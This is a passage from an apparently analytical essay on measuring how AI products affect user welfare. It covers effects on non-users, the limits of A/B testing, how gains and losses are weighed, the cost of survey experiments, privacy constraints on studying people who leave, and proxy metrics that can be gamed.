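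It is unclear how far this applies to AI. A chatbot that helps someone fix a boiler has no obvious effect on the neighbours, but students compete with each other, and many parents would apparently buy AI for their teenager even though they would prefer that no students used it. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents what they would pay for a premium AI subscription for their teenager. Parents would pay over 60% more if 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI than if 20% did. The researchers also told parents about a study in which students who had used unrestricted AI later did worse without it. This barely changed what parents would pay, but it raised from 44% to 57% the share who would prefer a world where no students used AI.

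AI could also harm people by drawing others away from a resource they share. *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (2025) models a choice between an AI and an online forum that becomes more useful as more people use it. It proves that the training schedule that earns the AI company the most can leave users worse off than if the AI didn't exist. Anyone who still relies on the forum would also be worse off. The proof shows that this is mathematically possible, but not how often it happens.

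An ordinary A/B test can't detect the effects of other people's use of AI. If that use makes students anxious or empties a forum, it does so in both arms, and the comparison cancels it out. To measure these effects, researchers would have to randomly assign whole schools, workplaces or towns and measure everyone in them, including people who never open the product.

### Adding up gains and losses

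Most changes help some people and harm others, so even complete data don't settle whether a change was good. Suppose a new version is worth $30 a month more to each of 20 heavy users, $5 a month less to each of 60 casual users, and the same as before to 20 others. The gains add up to $600 a month and the losses to $300, so the average person is $3 better off. But the median person loses $5, and a majority would vote against the change.

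Someone who adds up dollars would launch it because the winners gain more than enough to compensate the losers. But the company won't actually compensate them, and a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. If the casual users are poorer and each of their dollars counts more than twice as much as a winner's, the losses outweigh the gains. No experiment can determine that weight, just as none can determine how heavily a composite outcome should count leaving.

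A randomized experiment usually can't show how many people gained and how many lost, because nobody experiences both versions. Suppose 60% of people finish their work on time under the old version and 62% under the new one. That net change of two points could mean that 2% gained and nobody lost, that 40% gained and 38% lost, or anything in between. Companies can narrow the range by reporting results for groups they defined before the test, such as beginners or people on free accounts.

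### Cost and privacy

Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, so they can't survey leavers after each one. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, an experiment needs about 16/d² people in each arm. Detecting an effect of 0.1 on loneliness would take about 3,200 people in total. At the $22.25 that Zhao and colleagues paid each participant for completing all the surveys, this would cost about $71,000. A minor update might have an effect of 0.02, which would take about 80,000 people to detect and cost about $1.8 million. Measuring welfare for a few major changes, or for a year's changes together with a holdout group, makes more sense.

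Privacy limits how much a company can learn about people who left, even if it is willing to pay for the research. Someone who closes an account may not want to hear from the company again. Under the European Union's data protection law, people can in many circumstances require a company to erase their data, and companies shouldn't keep personal data longer than they need it. These protections are valuable, but the people who use them may be the most dissatisfied, so results that leave them out could be biased.

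A company could recruit a panel of users who agree, before it assigns them to a version, to answer surveys whether or not they stay. An independent research group could hold their contact details and give the company only average survey results. Random assignment within the panel would keep the comparison fair, but the results would apply only to the kind of person who volunteers.

Companies could also use a few expensive studies to learn which metrics that are cheap to collect predict welfare. Sigerson and colleagues describe how platforms already do this for long-term business results. They warn that a formula learned only from experiments needs at least as many long-run experiments as it has metrics, and that few companies have run enough. A metric can also stop being predictive once teams try to improve it. If people who return after seven days tend to stay for months, a team can send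 everyone a notification on day seven, and the metric will improve whether or not anyone benefits.
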